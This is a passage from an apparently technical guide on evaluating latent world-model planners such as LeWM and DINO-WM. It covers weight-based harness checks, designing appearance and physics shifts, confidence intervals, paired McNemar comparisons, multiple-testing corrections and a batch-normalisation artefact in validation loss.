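A published model's original weights are a baseline for the evaluation code. Singh ran LeWM's released weights through the same harness as the new checkpoints, and their 84 percent success rate was compatible with the published figure (p = 0.53). Singh's own training does not affect that result, so it tests the image normalisation, action scale, simulator, solver and success rule together. The same test had earlier revealed a wrong action scale that every internal check had missed.

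Checking the weights can also resolve conflicts between documents. LeWM's appendix lists one frame of context for the TwoRoom model, but the released configuration lists three. An array in the released weights has room for exactly three frames, which matches the configuration.

The number of episodes limits how precise a pass can be. Singh's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 71.5 to 91.7 percent, so a fault that lowered the planner's score by ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. Singh also tried seven combinations of goal and step budget, and an evaluator who tries enough combinations may find one that matches by chance. This is a minor concern here because the matching combination was the one in the released configuration and the other six scored 14 percent or less. A harness can also pass by repeating a mistake in the original evaluation, so the simulator and data checks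 are still necessary.

### Reading scores under familiar conditions

In the stable-worldmodel paper, Maes and colleagues report these success rates, in percent, under familiar conditions:

| Method | Image encoder | How it chooses actions | Push-T | OGBench Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Learned from the recordings | Search guided by predicted reward and value | 12 | 4 |
| GCBC | Pretrained DINOv2 | Policy that copies recorded actions | 75 | 84 |
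| LeWM | Learned from the recordings | Search for the goal's latent state | 94 | 72 |
| PLDM | Learned from the recordings | Search for the goal's latent state | 78 | 62 |
| DINO-WM | Pretrained DINOv2 | Search for the goal's latent state | 92 | 86 |

The paper reports 50 episodes, so each episode is worth two percentage points. LeWM succeeded in one more Push-T episode than DINO-WM. GCBC's 75 percent would be 37.5 successes out of 50, so it must come from a different number of episodes or an average of several runs. The paper describes the data, goal offset and solver settings for Push-T but not for Cube, which makes the Cube column harder to interpret.

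LeWM and PLDM are the most similar pair, since the library gives them the same architecture and they differ mainly in how training prevents collapse. LeWM leads by 16 points on Push-T and 10 on Cube. This is reasonable evidence for LeWM's training method under these conditions, though reusing published settings may have hurt PLDM more, since it has more loss weights to tune.

On Cube, GCBC copies recorded actions without predicting outcomes, yet it reaches 84 percent of the goals and beats both planners. Without this baseline, a score of 72 percent would look like good planning. Success on this version of Cube is therefore weak evidence that a planner has learned useful dynamics. World models may still be useful for the task, because a planner might do better on goals or in situations where the recorded actions are a poor guide.

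GCBC's features make the comparison less clear. The original method did not use DINOv2, but the stable-worldmodel library gives DINOv2 patch features to all of its goal-conditioned policies, so they share DINO-WM's advantage of a pretrained encoder. GCBC's lead over LeWM on Cube could come from those features, from copying actions instead of planning, or from both. On Push-T, GCBC's pretrained features make LeWM's result more impressive, because LeWM leads by 19 points despite learning its encoder from the recordings alone.

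DINO-WM is the fairer comparison for GCBC because both use DINOv2. DINO-WM scores 17 points higher than GCBC on Push-T and 2 points higher on Cube, where 2 points equals one episode. To measure how much the features contribute, an evaluator could train GCBC on LeWM's encoder and compare it with both LeWM and the DINOv2 version of GCBC. The table also omits GCIVL and GCIQL, two goal-conditioned policies that the library supports. They learn to estimate how good a state or action is for reaching a goal, and they favour recorded actions that did better than expected. They could therefore beat GCBC when the recordings include many poor actions.

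TD-MPC2 has the lowest scores in the table, but it was designed to learn online, and here it trained on a fixed set of recordings. An online method tries its own actions in the environment and trains on the results, so if it overestimates an unfamiliar action, the next batch of data can correct the mistake. With fixed recordings, it can't try the action, so the mistake can persist. The table also has no random-action score, so we can't tell whether 12 percent on Push-T is better than chance.

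To check their implementation of TD-MPC2, Maes and colleagues trained it online on nine control tasks and compared it with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. TD-MPC2 had the higher average reward on seven, although most of the differences were small. They conclude that the algorithm, not a fault in their code, caused its poor offline scores. The online runs show that the core implementation works, but they would not reveal a mistake in how the offline experiments loaded the recordings or defined rewards. A comparison of TD-MPC2 with the other methods as an online learner would need to let it practise on Push-T and Cube and report how many environment steps it used.

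## Designing the changed conditions

To find out whether a planner still works when conditions change, the evaluator has to decide what to change, by how much and in which combinations. The changes fall into five types:

| Shift | Example | Do the recorded actions still reach the goal? | Component it should trouble first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Red background | Yes | Encoder |
| Geometry | Larger block, moved door | Often not | Encoder and predictor |
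| Physics | Heavier block, more friction | Often not | Predictor |
| Trajectory source | Goals from a random policy | Yes | Predictor and cost, in unfamiliar arrangements |
| Goal distance | Offset of 100 steps instead of 25 | Yes, if the step budget allows | Cost and solver |

The last column is a prediction to test, because a fault in one component can spread to the others.

### Why colour and mass are different tests

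Let $s_t$ be the true state of the environment, $c$ its colours and $m$ its physical properties, such as mass. Then

$$o_t = \mathrm{render}(s_t, c), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, m).$$

Colour appears only in the first equation. Actions that bring the block to its goal on a white background also do so on a red one, so a planner that fails on red had a correct plan available. It may fail because the encoder, which was trained only on white backgrounds, maps the red scene to latent states that were absent from the predictor's training data. Distances between those states may also no longer correspond to distances in the world.

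Mass appears in the second equation, so the old actions may stop working when it changes. If each action is a force and there is no friction, a push of 1 newton moves a 1-kilogram block 2 metres from rest in 2 seconds, but moves a 2-kilogram block only 1 metre. If each action is instead a position that the agent moves to, and the agent is strong enough to push either block, the same actions may work for both. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the environment's controls work before deciding what a change in mass tests.

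A heavy block looks just like a light one in a single image, so the encoder gives both the same latent state. A predictor that receives several frames could in principle infer the mass from recent motion, but only if it was trained on blocks of different masses. Otherwise it predicts the movement of the block it was trained on, and the planner has to correct the error by replanning. If each plan is predicted to reach the goal but moves the block only half the remaining distance, a block that starts 40 units away is 20 units away after one plan and 10 after two. Success then depends on the distance threshold and the step budget as much as on the world model.

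Geometry mixes the two effects. A larger block looks different, and the agent touches it in different places.

Changing the trajectory source keeps the scene and physics the same but gives the planner unfamiliar arrangements of agent and block. This can sharply reduce success. In their February 2026 paper, Maes and colleagues report that DINO-WM reached 94 percent of Push-T goals taken from expert trajectories and 12 percent of those taken from a random policy's.

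### Changing the simulator or the image

The stable-worldmodel library offers two ways to change a scene. In fully supported environments, such as Push-T, the evaluator sets named factors of variation in the simulator, such as `agent.color`, `block.scale` or `physics.floor.friction`. Atari games and the survival game Craftax don't expose their internals, so the library provides wrappers, code that alters each rendered frame before it reaches the planner. The eleven visual wrappers include ones that blur the image, add noise, remove the colour, shift the picture or cover parts of it with solid patches. They change only what the planner sees, so they cannot test a change in physics. An evaluator can combine them with simulator factors.

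By default, the library draws a new value for each chosen factor at every reset, but the evaluator can pin a value instead. Pinning suits a controlled comparison because every episode then has the same change. Sampling gives an average that depends on the range sampled. If half the sampled friction values are close to the one used in training, a planner that fails on all the others can still score about 50 percent. When sampling, the evaluator should give every planner the same values.

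Maes and colleagues explain that simulator factors stay constant through an episode, so a failure can be attributed to a lasting change in the environment rather than to noise that differs from frame to frame. The wrappers for colour jitter, occlusion and image shifts also change their settings only at each reset, but another wrapper adds patches that move during the episode. These patches create motion that no action caused, which may disturb the predictor as well as the encoder.

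In dataset-driven evaluation, the simulator also has to return to a recorded state. If it resets after applying the factors, it could overwrite a changed position or velocity. Reading the factor values back just before the first action would reveal the overwrite.

### The order of the tests

A sound design moves from no change to many:

1. Run the unchanged control.
2. Change one factor at a time.
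3. Increase the severity of each factor in steps.
4. Test chosen pairs of factors.
5. Change all the factors together.

If the goals in the changed scenes come from a random policy, the goals in the control must too. Otherwise the difference between the two scores reflects both the changed factor and the trajectory source.

The four Push-T regimes from Maes and colleagues follow this order only partly. The first three change only the trajectories, and the fourth changes all the factors at once, so it cannot show which factor lowered performance. The fourth may also contain different tasks, because the random policy acted in the altered scenes. For example, a larger block is easier to bump into, so more goals would require the agent to move it.

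A test needs several levels of severity because two planners can rank differently under mild and severe changes. One planner may succeed 85 percent of the time under mild changes and then drop to 10 percent as they become severe, while another declines steadily from 80 to 50 percent. Maes and colleagues varied severity on Push-T by adding more and more solid squares to the image. A few squares had little effect on the planners, but success fell rapidly as more were added.

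Maes and colleagues also varied the background over a colour wheel, with white at the centre and stronger colours towards the edge. LeWM's success stayed high near white and fell sharply towards red, blue and purple, but stayed higher towards green. They suggest that green is easier because the normal scene contains a green marker for the target. Colours equally far from white can differ in difficulty, so results for one colour do not show how a planner handles background colour in general.

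### What single-factor tests miss

Suppose a grey block normally lies on a white background. An evaluator changes the background to dark blue, then the block, then both, and gets these invented success rates:

| | White background | Dark blue background |
|---|---|---|
| Grey block | 90% | 80% |
| Dark blue block | 80% | 5% |

Each change alone costs 10 points. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would leave 70 percent. The actual result is 5 percent, because the block has become invisible. The interaction, the part that the separate effects do not explain, is

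$$5 - 80 - 80 + 90 = -65 \text{ points}.$$

An evaluator who tested only single factors would conclude that the planner copes well with colour. Two changes might also partly cancel each other. For example, a heavier block moves less when the agent pushes it, but a more slippery floor lets it slide farther.

Maes and colleagues tested 13 factors on Push-T, which form 78 pairs. They report that one planning experiment takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor. At five minutes each, testing every pair at one severity would take six and a half hours per planner. Testing five levels of each factor would mean 1,950 combinations and take almost a week. Slower planners such as DINO-WM would take much longer. It therefore makes sense to choose pairs of factors whose effects are likely to depend on each other, such as two colours that set the contrast, or mass and friction.

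The test that changes all factors together comes last because a failure there is hard to interpret. It is most useful for a planner that has passed the earlier tests, since it can reveal interactions that the chosen pairs of factors did not cover.

### Is the changed task still solvable?

An oracle with access to the true state can show whether the agent can still reach the goal after a change in physics. It would not reveal that the dark blue block is hard to see against the dark blue background, because it doesn't use the image. Tests of planners that work from pixels also need a visibility check. The evaluator can render the scene with the block in two places and compare the images. If they are identical, no planner can determine from a single image which place the block is in.

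This could affect the colour-wheel results. The Push-T agent is blue, so a strong blue background may hide it, and some of LeWM's failures there could come from missing information. Solid squares can also cover the block or the agent. An evaluator who wants to test only how the planner handles unfamiliar colours should exclude such combinations. Each factor definition in the library can include a rule that rejects unsuitable samples.

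Changing an object's geometry can make the recorded start or goal impossible. Suppose the agent was touching the block in the recorded goal frame. If the evaluator enlarges the block by 3 units on each side, the agent and the block will overlap by 3 units at their recorded positions. A physics engine will typically push them apart, so the agent can never reach the recorded arrangement. The evaluator should restore both the start and the goal state in the changed simulator and check that no object moves by itself in either one.

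### Which scene the goal image shows

When the evaluator changes the current view, the goal image may or may not change with it. Let $E(s, c)$ be the encoding of state $s$ under the colours $c$. If the current background is red and the goal image has a white one, the cost at the true goal is

$$\lVert E(s_g, \text{red}) - E(s_g, \text{white}) \rVert^2,$$

even if the predictor is perfect. Unless the encoder ignores the background, this cost is above zero. No action can repaint the background, so the agent generally cannot reach any state whose encoding matches the goal's, however good the dynamics model is.

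This can also move the place where the planner stops. Suppose the agent moves along a line, and its encoder outputs $(x, 0)$ at position $x$ on white and $(x+3, 4)$ on red. The goal is at position 10 in a white image, so its encoding is $(10, 0)$. On red, the cost of ending at $x$ is

$$(x + 3 - 10)^2 + 4^2 = (x - 7)^2 + 16.$$

The lowest cost is at position 7, so a perfect search with a perfect predictor stops 3 units short. If the red background had changed only the second number, the minimum would have stayed at 10 and the mismatch would have done no harm. A mismatch therefore makes the latent goal unreachable but does not always harm the plan, and the success rate alone is not enough to determine how much of a failure the mismatch caused.

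The goal image can come from either the changed scene or the original scene, but the two versions of the test support different claims. Using an image from the changed scene tests whether the planner works in that scene. Using one from the original scene also tests whether the encoder recognises the same arrangement under two appearances, which matters if a user photographs the goal on one day and runs the robot on another. Running both versions on the same episodes shows how much the mismatch in appearance reduces performance.

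In stable-worldmodel, whether the goal image shows the changed conditions may depend on how the evaluator introduces the change. If someone records new trajectories in the changed scene, the goal frames include the change. If someone applies factors while evaluating old recordings, the goal frames include it only if the software renders them again. Maes and colleagues write that dataset-driven evaluation uses the recorded frame as its target and accepts factor settings, but they do not say whether it redraws that frame. A mismatch between the goal image and the changed scene could therefore be part of the reason for the low Push-T scores under individual factors. Wrappers could cause the same mismatch, since a goal frame from the dataset may bypass them. Anyone running the library can check for a mismatch by saving the current and goal images that reach the encoder at the first step and comparing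 their backgrounds.

### Zero-shot testing, varied training and adaptation

An 80 percent success rate on red backgrounds can support three claims, depending on what the planner experienced beforehand.

In zero-shot testing, the training data contains no red backgrounds and the weights stay fixed during the test. Success suggests that what the model learned on white backgrounds carries over to red ones. However, DINO-WM's encoder was pretrained on a huge variety of photographs, so a test on red is zero-shot only with respect to the Push-T recordings.

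A second approach is to vary the conditions in training, which stable-worldmodel supports by sampling factors while it collects data. Success on red then shows that the model learned to handle a variation included in its training. After training on friction values from 0.5 to 1.5, a test at 1.2 measures interpolation and a test at 2.0 measures extrapolation. To measure the benefit of variety, the evaluator should train a second model on the same number of episodes without variation. The evaluator should also test both models under the usual condition, since spreading the data over many conditions may lower success there.

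A system adapts during testing when it updates its model with data from the changed environment. Ordinary replanning does not count as adaptation, because it uses new observations without changing the model. Success shows that the system can learn the new conditions from the data it was allowed to use, so the evaluator has to report how much data that was. The evaluator should also report whether the model returns to its original weights after each episode. If it doesn't, the model starts the fiftieth episode already updated on data from the previous 49, and the success rate depends on the order of the episodes. The control is the same planner with adaptation switched off.

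### An accidental change of renderer

Conditions can also change unintentionally. Singh first used a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom that looked slightly different from the original, with an inset border, marks at the corners of the border, and a narrower, higher door. Its frames were 61.03 away from the nearest training frame, compared with a normal spacing of 2.43. Planning did worse than random actions in all three training runs that Singh tested in this imitation.

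The imitation differed from TwoRoom in more than its drawing style, so Singh changed only the renderer and kept the dynamics fixed. The result was 57.5, nearly the same as the original anomalous value of 56.6. The change in rendering was therefore enough to explain the failures.

The linear readout of the agent's position had an $R^2$ of 0.99, but Singh scored it on real frames, so it did not reveal the problem. The simulator also provides the agent's true position for frames from the imitation, so scoring the readout on those frames would have tested whether the encoder still worked on the images that the planner was using.

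The distance that Singh's evaluation script now checks is

$$d = \operatorname*{median}_{o} \; \min_i \lVert \mathrm{enc}(o) - \mathrm{enc}(o_i) \rVert,$$

where $o$ runs over the evaluation frames and $o_i$ over the training frames. The limit of 1.0, above which the script reports no success rate, works only for recorded states that the simulator has redrawn. A genuine frame from a new position would typically lie about 2.43 from its nearest neighbour and would fail the check. The limit also applies only to encoders with a similar latent scale, so for other models it is better to compare $d$ with the normal spacing.

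The check can miss some problems. A change in friction does not alter the images, so $d$ stays near zero. A collapsed encoder gives a distance of zero whatever the change. A median can miss a problem that affects only a few frames, such as those near the door, so it is worth reporting a high percentile as well. A large distance does not prove that planning will fail, because the shift may not change the ranking of plans.

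When the evaluator changes the appearance on purpose, the distance $d$ should be large, and withholding the result would defeat the purpose of the test. The check should therefore determine whether to report a result only for the unchanged control. In the changed conditions, the evaluator can report $d$ alongside the success rate as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the images are to that encoder.

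### Training on clean scenes and testing on randomised ones

Researchers tested visual robustness in reinforcement learning well before LeWM. In 2021, Austin Stone and colleagues introduced the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark for agents that learn control from pixels amid visual distractions. Maes and colleagues group it with several benchmarks that cover only visual changes and only particular families of environments. Their own library also varies geometric and physical factors.

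Robotics now has many benchmarks for generalisation, but few test a world model by acting on its predictions. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks and found that 113 score task success, 43 score predictions without acting on them, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the result.

One common design trains a robot policy on clean scenes and tests it on both clean and randomised ones. An October 2026 study by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, used this design with RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The policies in the study turn an image and a written instruction directly into actions. Some also learn to predict future image features, but none searches over action sequences as LeWM's planner does. The scores therefore tell us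 little about latent planners, though the design would suit them. The table gives average success rates for four of the policies:

| Policy | Clean test | Randomised test |
|---|---|---|
| AHA-WAM, an existing system | 64.3% | 3.2% |
| Baseline without future prediction | 52.3% | 12.7% |
| Baseline with added tokens that predict the future | 64.7% | 12.6% |
| π0.5, pretrained on robot data | 69.1% | 46.4% |

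AHA-WAM and a baseline with future prediction added would both look like clear improvements over the original baseline if they were tested only on clean scenes. AHA-WAM scores 12 points higher than the baseline on clean scenes but more than 9 points lower on randomised ones. Adding future prediction raises the baseline's success by 12.4 points on clean scenes but makes no difference on randomised ones.

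π0.5 loses 23 points where the baseline loses 40. Its pretraining may have included more varied scenes, so training on clean RoboTwin scenes does not make this a zero-shot test in the strict sense.

The randomised score also cannot show which change caused the failures. To separate the causes, Ma and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that reports results for seven kinds of change separately. Their baseline had a success rate of 96.7 percent on the original LIBERO tasks and 71.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus overall. Within LIBERO-Plus, the rate was 96.0 percent when the lighting changed and 48.2 percent when the camera changed.

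## How many episodes, seeds and checkpoints a claim needs

A planner that scores 60 percent in one evaluation may score 70 percent in the next with the same world model. The new starts and goals may be easier, or the solver may sample better candidates. Retraining the model from new random weights can also change the score. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test across each source of variation that the claim is meant to cover.

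| What varies | How to measure it | Claim that it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Run more starts and goals | These weights reach a certain share of such goals |
| Solver seed | Repeat the same episodes with new random numbers | The score doesn't depend on a lucky search |
| Training seed | Retrain from new initial weights | The training method produces good planners |
| Checkpoint | Evaluate several epochs or training setups | The result is not peculiar to one set of weights |
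| Changed condition | Test several colours, shapes or masses | The planner copes with new colours, shapes or masses in general |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, makes the last row's point about unseen objects, that the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. The same applies to colours.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) evaluated unmodified LeWM checkpoints with three planning seeds and 50 episodes per seed. Success ranged from 84 to 96 percent on Push-T, from 82 to 88 percent on TwoRoom and from 58 to 84 percent on Cube. The seeds seem to have changed the episodes as well as the search. If every seed had used the same 50 episodes, the episode count for each of the three starting regions on Push-T would be a multiple of three, but two of the counts are not. Different samples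 of 50 episodes could easily produce the ranges on Push-T and TwoRoom. On Cube, the standard deviation across seeds was 13.1 points, about twice what episode sampling alone would typically produce.

The solver's seed usually matters less. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* reports standard deviations of about 0.5 to 4.7 points over five planner seeds with the weights fixed, in one of its protocols. Singh's evaluations use a fixed seed, so rerunning one reproduces every outcome exactly. That makes the result easy to check, but it doesn't show how the planner would do with other seeds.

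### What fifty episodes can show

Suppose a planner reaches 10 of 50 goals. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent episodes, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. Here $\hat p$ is 0.2, so the numerator is $0.238 \pm 0.117$ and the denominator is 1.077. The interval runs from 11 to 33 percent.

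The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For 47 successes in 50, it gives an upper limit above 100 percent, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 83.8 to 97.9 percent. For 50 successes in 50, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width.

The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 51 successes in 256 episodes, the interval runs from 15.5 to 25.2 percent, a little less than half as wide as with a fifth as many episodes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals for only ten trials. With 5 successes in 10, the interval runs from 24 to 76 percent.

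Comparing two planners takes more episodes, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5 percent level, each planner needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes. For 60 against 70 percent this gives 353, close to the 356 in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. For 20 against 30 percent it gives 290. With only 50 episodes each, the true rates would have to be about as far apart as 50 and 76 percent.

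*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percent. That is too few for an unpaired comparison on one task. If the true success rates were 60 and 70 percent, 100 episodes per policy would show a significant difference only about a third of the time.

A continuous score, such as the final distance to the goal, can reduce the number of episodes a comparison needs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with a success-or-failure score and 18 with a continuous one. The evaluator still has to report the success rate, since a planner can get closer on average without reaching more goals.

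Stopping early is another way to save trials, but an evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test after every episode and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get too many false positives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential test for comparing robot policies that allows repeated checks and works with graded scores. The test is most useful on physical robots, where each trial takes a person's time.

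### Comparing planners on the same episodes

When two planners attempt the same episodes, only the episodes where one succeeds and the other fails count toward the difference between them. On TwoRoom at offset 25, Singh's corrected checkpoint reached 47 of 50 goals and LeWM's released weights reached 42. The corrected checkpoint reached every goal the released weights did, plus five more, and both missed the remaining three.

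If the two checkpoints were equally good, each of those five episodes would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all five favour the same checkpoint is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Fisher's exact test, which treats the scores as two independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.20. Pairing therefore makes the evidence stronger, but the paired p-value is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only five disagreements, no result could have reached that threshold. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the corrected checkpoint is better or that the two are equal.

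The totals alone are not enough to calculate the paired p-value. If the corrected checkpoint had gained eight episodes and lost three, the scores would still be 47 and 42, but the p-value would be 0.23. The corrected checkpoint gained eleven episodes and lost three against Singh's earlier checkpoint, which reached 39 goals, for a p-value of 0.057. This 16-point gap gave nearly the same p-value as the 10-point gap because the corrected checkpoint lost three episodes.

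Comparing planners on the same scenes and solver seeds can make small differences detectable. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) made this kind of paired comparison between a planner that combines the cost estimates of three LeWM checkpoints and planners that use a single checkpoint. On 250 Push-T scenes, the combined planner reached 92.0 percent of goals, and the single-checkpoint planners averaged 89.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the gain was 0.4 to 4.5 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,300 episodes per planner to detect a 2.4-point gain reliably.

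Rerunning an episode with a new solver seed does not create another independent episode. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) runs every start and goal pair with three solver seeds and averages the results within each pair, so its 300 pairs at each offset count as 300 observations, not 900.

### Testing a dozen factors

An evaluator who tests many factors will find some apparent effects by chance. If none of the 13 factors that Maes and colleagues varied on Push-T had any effect, 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level would have a 49 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

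The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 13 tests each p-value must be below 0.05/13, or about 0.0038. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent or less, even though the tests share a control and are not independent. The stricter threshold also lowers power, so detecting the difference between 60 and 70 percent would take about 630 unpaired episodes per condition instead of 356.

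Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni with less loss of power. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, the first two pass, because 0.05/12 is about 0.0042, and the third fails. Bonferroni would pass only the first, because it compares every p-value with 0.05/13, which is about 0.0038.

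The number of tests should include every comparison that could have led to the claim. Testing 13 factors on three planners makes 39 comparisons, even if the evaluator reports only the most striking one. An evaluator who wants to make a strong claim about one factor can name it in advance and label the other tests exploratory.

### What another training seed adds

More episodes cannot compensate for too few training runs. Suppose retraining changes a planner's true success rate with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the evaluator tests $S$ training runs on $n$ separate episodes each. If $p$ is the average success rate, the standard error of the mean is roughly

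$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{nS}}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 5 points and $p$ at 80 percent, three runs of 50 episodes give a standard error of 4.4 points. With three runs, unlimited episodes per run would reduce it only to 2.9 points, while ten runs of 50 episodes would reduce it to 2.4.

In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues retrained with three seeds and tested each run on the same 50 Push-T trajectories. They report low variance for LeWM and higher variance for PLDM. This is some evidence that LeWM's Push-T result is repeatable, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, and the finding may not hold in TwoRoom.

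*WARP-JEPA* (2026) also used three training seeds but raised the number of Push-T tasks from 50 to 250 per seed. The extra tasks make each model's score more precise, but there are still only three models. The paper reports standard errors over the seeds. With three values, a 95 percent interval based on the t-distribution extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so small error bars can make the result look more certain than it is.

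*PhyLatent* (2026) evaluated one checkpoint per method on each task, with six seeds and 600 episodes, and states that its seeds do not measure variability between training runs. Its intervals can therefore support a claim about those checkpoints, but not about what another training run would produce.

A claim about a new training method also needs a control with the same amount of training. Cheung and He continued training the released LeWM weights with an added loss that encouraged the encoder to represent physical state. On TwoRoom, one-step error fell by 91.8 percent. It fell by 93.1 percent when they trained for the same five epochs without the added loss, so the improvement came from the extra training rather than the new loss.

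Reinforcement learning has had similar problems with small numbers of runs. *Physical AI* repeats the recommendation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* to use confidence intervals, performance profiles and robust averages such as the interquartile mean. A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which reduces the influence of a few extreme runs. A robustness study should still report those extremes, since they may be the failures the study is meant to find.

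For robots, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting statistical analysis, the full experimental conditions, metrics besides success rate, and a description of how the policy failed. Cheung and He recommend pairing seeds in both training and evaluation and publishing the spread of results.

### A preregistered effect that disappeared

Singh also ran a careful experiment whose result did not generalise. Li, Wang and Liu (2026) had argued that latent distance does not distinguish being close to a goal from being able to reach it. If so, a planner should do worse when it must first move away from the goal, for example to get around a wall.

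Singh built 110 pairs of TwoRoom episodes. In each pair, one episode had its goal in the agent's room and the second had its goal in the other room. The goal distances within a pair differed by a median of 0.02 units. Singh calculated that this design had an 82 percent chance of detecting a 20-point effect, and published the design, the decision rules and the list of 220 episodes before running any of them. Singh later ran the experiment twice more, first with the same checkpoint and a corrected action scale, then with a checkpoint trained on the corrected data pipeline.

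| Checkpoint | Same room | Other room | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, original action scale | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) | 0.000000034 |
| Earlier, corrected action scale | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) | 0.054 |
| Corrected | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 (−16.4 to 3.7) | 0.248 |

Judging by the first p-value, chance differences between episodes are very unlikely to have produced the 39-point gap. But every episode used the same weights and the same way of supplying actions. Preregistration stopped Singh from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, but it could not correct a wrong action scale already in the planner. Fixing the scale removed about two thirds of the effect without changing the weights.

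To generalise to the method, we would also need to know how much the effect varies between checkpoints, which we can't estimate from one checkpoint. A thousand more episodes would have made the p-value smaller but would not have told us this. Two checkpoints give an estimate, but it is too imprecise to be much use. If we treated +12.7 and −6.4 as random draws from all the checkpoints the method might produce, the 95 percent interval for the average effect would extend about 121 points either side of +3, which covers every possible value.

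The last row does not show that the effect reverses, because its interval includes zero. Overall success was also much lower than in the row above, at 17.7 percent compared with 68.2 percent, which could hide a real difference. The corrected checkpoint differs from the earlier one in context length, learning rate and data handling, so the change in the effect between them does not measure training-seed variation. Singh concludes that an effect measured on one reproduction checkpoint should not be read as a property of the method.

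Preregistration is also less useful when the prediction is likely to come true by chance. Lu and colleagues followed good practice by fixing nine hypotheses before labelling their test data. One was that their combined planner would choose better actions than single checkpoints in at least half of 18 configurations, and it did so in 12. But if the method had no effect and the configurations were independent, it would still have had a 59 percent chance of meeting that target.

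### A validation loss that measured the wrong thing

Evaluators often need to choose one checkpoint from each training run, and many choose the one with the lowest validation loss. In three of Singh's four runs, the validation loss rose and fell with no trend. Singh believed for a week that the predictor was not converging, although the training loss in the same log file was flat or falling throughout.

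The cause was a batch-normalisation layer. During training, such a layer rescales each feature using the mean and variance of the current batch. During evaluation, it uses running averages stored from earlier batches:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{stored}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{stored}}}}.$$

In Singh's corrected checkpoint, a typical stored variance was 0.00019, so the layer divided by its square root, 0.014, multiplying any error by about 72. If the weights had changed enough to move the true mean by 0.01, the output would be off by 0.72. In LeWM's released weights, the stored variance was 0.0172, and the same change in the mean would shift the output by only 0.076. The layer's usual small constant and learned scaling do not matter here.

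Poor generalisation can also produce a low training loss and a high validation loss. To separate the two explanations, Singh scored the same weights on both sets of clips with the network in each mode:

| Corrected checkpoint | Held-out clips | Training clips |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation mode | 4.6034 | 4.5525 |
| Training mode | 0.0151 | 0.0149 |

The loss is nearly the same on held-out and training clips, so poor generalisation does not explain it. Switching modes changes the loss by a factor of about 300, which indicates that the stored statistics caused almost all of the reported loss.

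One run gave further evidence by accident, because a faulty schedule lowered the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ and then raised it again. When the rate was lowest, the weights barely moved, so the stored averages caught up and the two modes gave the same loss. As the rate rose, the gap grew to 186-fold. The training script saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss as the "best", and this came from the epoch where the modes agreed. The script had therefore selected the checkpoint whose normalisation layer was best calibrated. The model at that epoch may also have been good, but its lower loss was not evidence that it was better than the others.

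The recalibration check takes a few minutes:

1. Keep all the weights fixed and reset the layer's stored mean and variance.
2. Pass 100 to 200 training batches through the network in training mode and average their statistics.
3. Return to evaluation mode and measure the held-out loss again.
4. Repeat the procedure on a checkpoint whose two modes already agree, to confirm that its loss barely changes.

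Recalibration cut the corrected checkpoint's held-out loss from 4.6034 to 0.0086. The new loss is below the training-mode figure, probably because training mode also applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The loss for the run without the data corrections fell from 1.4585 to 0.3064, almost exactly its training-mode value. An evaluator should recalibrate every checkpoint in a comparison or none of them, because even a small change in the stored statistics can alter individual planning outcomes.

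### Choosing checkpoints without the shifted test set

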